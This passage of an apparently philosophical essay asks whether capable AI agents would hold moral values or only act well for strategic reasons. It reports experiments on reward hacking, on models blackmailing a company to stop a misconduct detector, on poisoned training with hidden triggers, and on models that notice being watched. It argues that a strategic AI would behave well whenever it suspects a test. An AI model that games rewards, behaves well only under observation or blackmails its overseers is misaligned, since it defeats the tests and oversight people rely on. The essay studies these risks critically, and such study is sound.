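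The reply also assumes that there are several agents. A single AI that dominated everyone else would not need partners, so it would have no strategic use for a moral code. Such dominance may be unlikely, because several companies are building systems of similar ability. Each system also runs as many copies with different instructions, and these would have to coordinate before they could act as one. But many AIs are not necessarily safer for people than one. If they dealt mainly with each other, they could develop an excellent moral code that did not protect people.

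### Whether a better calculator needs rules

People may do better by following rules than by calculating, because they make mistakes and find calculation tiring. An agent that is better at calculating makes fewer mistakes and tires less. If people internalise moral rules because of these limits, a highly capable agent may have less reason to internalise them.

Others may refuse to deal with an agent that looks for exceptions to moral rules, however well it calculates, because they don't trust it. If people could inspect an AI's reasoning, it would therefore have a strategic reason to be an agent that doesn't look for such exceptions. It would lose that reason if it could fake what people saw or no longer needed their trust.

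Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether reasoning makes language models less cooperative. Each model joined a group of four in a public goods game, the shared-pool game that Rand, Greene and Nowak had used with people. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, but in about a third when the researchers had it work through 15 steps of reasoning first. o1, a related model built to reason before answering, contributed in 20 of 100. The drop was even larger for Google's Gemini models, from 100 to 2, but slight for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 99 to 93.

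Over ten rounds, all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by exploiting it, but groups with more o1 players earned less. Since o1 did so badly when grouped only with other o1 players, its selfishness wasn't a good long-term strategy. This counts against the assumption that more reasoning brings better strategy, at least for these models, whose only information about future interactions was that they were uncertain. A more capable reasoner might have seen the advantage of cooperating.

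These models are now old, and newer ones aren't simply more selfish. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model either cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma far more than the human range of 20 to 50 per cent or didn't cooperate at all. People's contributions usually decline over a repeated public goods game, but of the eleven models with complete results, seven ended up contributing more than they had at the start, three contributed the same and one contributed less. It would be rash to predict from these results how a far more capable system would play.

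### Intelligence and final goals

Even if a capable agent always acted well, it might do so for the same reason as Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest because it is good for business. Intelligence would not rule this out if Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at achieving goals, could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. His example is a superintelligence, an AI with abilities far beyond any human's, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns everything into paperclips, including people.

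Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant facts may depend on each other, in which case an AI that became highly intelligent would probably acquire moral abilities along the way. He cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits, but O'Connor cites findings that sociopaths reason and learn perfectly well.

Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that moral understanding doesn't entail moral motivation. A superintelligence might give better answers than anyone ever has about what it ought to do, and write excellent papers on ethics, without caring about acting morally. It could also reconsider its goals and find no reason to change them. An agent that wants paperclips will expect fewer of them if it starts wanting something else, so the change would usually be a mistake by the standard of its present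 goal.

People seem to change their final goals. Dung suggests in reply that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This isn't very convincing, because a hunger striker can at least overrule the drive for food. His better answer is that people and AIs are very different, so even if intelligence shapes human goals, it need not shape an AI's.

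Another objection comes from metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are. It assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without having some motivation to do it. If so, a superintelligence would seem to have a motive to act morally. Each assumption has respectable support among philosophers. But as Dung points out, the last one concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If an AI said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, the assumption would imply only that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, and wouldn't have prevented the killing.

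Dung also appeals to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it the most reward. Developers can choose almost any reward, and the system can become very good at collecting it. Some systems have learned to collect points in video games by circling endlessly instead of playing properly. Dung admits that training for a wide range of real tasks might restrict which rewards would work. He assumes that the reward determines the system's final goal, which may be too simple, because training can change a system's behaviour in ways that nobody rewarded.

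His defence shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee morality, but it doesn't refute Railton's hypothesis as a claim about what is likely. Even if a brilliant agent could be built without moral motives, the usual ways of building one may still tend to produce them.

### Whether learning a goal leads to ethics

Unlike Dung's paperclip maximiser, the AI in *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) starts without knowing exactly what its final goal is. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't specify whether staples count, or objects too small to hold paper, or paperclips that nobody will ever use because there are no people left. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to work out its final goal as it went along.

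Petersen thinks a capable agent would seek coherence, adjusting its beliefs and possible goals until they fit together. It would want its goal to fit with the aims of its successors, including later versions and copies of itself. It would also see that it was the successor of its designers, and so treat their aims as relevant to its own. The boundaries between agents are blurred for software that can copy itself, so it would find no clear point at which to stop including others' aims, and would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this reasoning is ethical reasoning, or very close to it.

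The weakest step in Petersen's argument is the one from the designers' aims to the AI's own. A grown child may understand why her parents wanted her to become a doctor, and even that they raised her for it, without wanting to be one. Petersen could answer that she already has other goals, whereas his AI is still working out what it wants. But an AI could use its designers' intentions to decide what counts as a paperclip without giving any weight to anyone else's interests. Petersen accepts that his argument doesn't cover AIs with simple, precisely specified goals, and he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, so his view is much closer to Bostrom's than his title suggests.

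Reflection could also weaken moral values. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) considers arguments that people's values are unjustified because natural selection shaped them without regard to moral truth. The paper compares this to discovering that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia only because somebody gave you a pill that made you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

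An AI that had learned human values might apply such an argument to them and give them up. Even a bad argument could have this effect if the AI found it convincing. The change might be for the better, since some philosophers think evolutionary explanations undermine selfish values but not impartial benevolence. But people who rely on an AI's ability to reflect can't assume that it will keep its benevolence when it rejects other values.

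### When acting well loses points

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine language models play the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, with and without a moral story. In one story, two AI companies compete for users. A company that violates its users' privacy wins three quarters of the market if its rival doesn't, but both do worse if both violate it than if neither does. In another, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully.

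All nine models cooperated more when there was a moral story. GPT-4o's average cooperation rate rose from 20 to 68 per cent. But the rates with a story ranged from 8 per cent for Qwen-3 to 76 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, and all nine behaved less morally when a low payoff could end the game for them.

In these runs, the opponent always cooperated or always defected, whatever the model did, so cooperating could bring nothing in return, even in the long term. A model might have cooperated to try to get the opponent to cooperate, but that wouldn't explain why a moral story made such a difference. The stories seem to have changed what the models treated as appropriate. The effect of the threat to end the game shows that the stories' influence competes with incentives.

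Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, more carefully separated what benefits an agent from what benefits the pair. An agent could take a safe reward of 0.35, or forgo it and pay a fee to discover a hidden danger facing another agent. In the clearest version, Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour so that paying the fee always led to success, worth 1 point in total to the pair, and varied the agent's share of that point. If the fee is 0.10, the agent gives up 0.45 by helping (the safe reward plus the fee), so it benefits only if its share exceeds 0.45. The pair benefits whatever the share, because the total of 1 point exceeds 0.45.

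GPT-5.6 Sol followed its incentives almost exactly. It never helped when it stood to lose 0.05 and always helped when it stood to gain 0.05. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9 per cent of the cases where helping lost it points, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3 per cent. All three understood the payoffs perfectly when Malenfant tested them, so miscalculation doesn't explain why the Claude models helped at a loss. In some of their explanations, they acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent safe.

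This looks like the difference between strategy and value, but two other results complicate that reading. Opus helped in only 14.8 per cent of the cases where it would lose 0.05 by helping, so it apparently helped more often when it stood to lose more, which neither explanation predicts. Fable was far less helpful in the full game, where its partner wasn't scripted. In that game, it chose to discover the danger in about 56 per cent of cases when doing so was free, 6 per cent when the fee was 0.15, and none when it was 0.40.

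It is also unclear whether the models wanted the points. A person who gives up money usually loses something she could have used, but a language model that gives up points may be playing the way it thinks a helpful assistant would. Malenfant's results show which models act on the payoffs they are assigned, but a test of values would have to offer an agent something it independently wants.

### What training teaches besides the conduct

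The fourth step of the argument is that an agent that acts morally comes to value doing so. Experiments on misconduct suggest that what a system learns from its conduct depends on how training presents that conduct.

In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Jose and Stastny trained a language model on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, in a simpler version of an experiment that MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025. The model could earn its reward by cheating, known as reward hacking, for example by making a program exit before the tests ran. Jose and Stastny then put the model in situations unrelated to coding. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to detect AI misconduct. In another, it could frame a colleague to increase its own influence.

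Models that had learned to cheat on the tests behaved worse in these situations. But when the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the models cheated just as before, and afterwards scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. A child who learns to tackle people in rugby doesn't usually conclude that she may knock them over in the street, and something similar may have happened here. The effect isn't fully established, because Jose and Stastny note that another team found no measurable benefit from such instructions when testing different models.

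Jose and Stastny also tried to teach a model the excuse in advance, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended this view in debate. Yet when it learned to cheat, it became more prone to wider misconduct than models that had never seen the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. So a model's stated views may be a poor guide to what it will learn from later experience.

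Good conduct can be misleading in the same way. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were harmful when they mentioned feeling bored on a fishing trip, although the question had nothing to do with recipes. In another experiment, models trained to write insecure code, and then trained on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, still misbehaved when prompts resembled code. Telling a model during training that bad conduct was acceptable had a similar weakness, because later instructions of the same form could set off misconduct, even if they meant the opposite.

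These experiments show that a model can behave well consistently in one range of situations without having a general concern for others. They used artificial training data, however, and don't show that every well-behaved model has some hidden behaviour. An AI rewarded for honest dealing might become honest, or it might learn to deal honestly only in situations that resemble its training.

### Relying on incentives and relying on values

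People who don't know whether an agent cares about them can still rely on its incentives, as the café owner does with his regulars. They need to know roughly what the agent wants and make sure it would lose more than it gained by misbehaving.

Values can protect people when incentives fail, but they are harder to verify. Developers have some advantages over parents. They can choose what an AI learns from, reward it directly and alter it if the result is bad, so they don't have to wait for strategy to produce moral values. But Jose and Stastny's documents show that an attempt to change a system's behaviour can fail even when it appears to succeed.

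To test whether an agent acts well because of its values or its incentives, researchers can change what it gains by acting well while keeping the harm to others the same, as Malenfant did. They can also change whether it thinks anyone is watching. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) describes an experiment in which some models were told that researchers were their audience but weren't monitoring them, and others were told that they were completely isolated. But the models only took part in a debate, so they had nothing to gain by cheating. A better test would give an agent something real to gain by harming a victim who could never retaliate, while the agent believed no one was watching.

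Asking an agent what it would do is less informative than observing what it does. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks a model three questions about the same dilemma: what is right, what people would do, and what the model itself would do. This separates moral judgement from intention, which is useful if Dung is right that an agent can have the first without the second. But a strategic agent has a reason to state good intentions whether or not it has them.

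Such an agent also has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test, so the better it is at strategy, the less observers can learn about its values from its good conduct. Suppose observers think an AI is equally likely to have good values or to be purely strategic. An AI with good values passes 99 per cent of tests, and a strategic one passes only those it recognises as tests. If the strategic AI would recognise half of them, a single pass raises the observers' confidence that the AI has good values from 50 to 66 per cent. If it would recognise 90 per cent, a pass raises their confidence only to 52 per cent, and if it would recognise 99 per cent, their confidence stays at 50 per cent.

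Bad behaviour is better evidence of an agent's values than good behaviour. An agent that harms a helpless victim for gain, when it believes nobody will know, probably doesn't value the victim much. An agent that spares the victim may care about her, or it may have guessed that someone was watching. If researchers could read its aims directly from its internal workings, they wouldn't have to infer them from its behaviour. If they can't, most of the evidence about an AI's values will come from the period when people can still switch it off or retrain it, which is when a purely strategic agent has the best reason to behave well.
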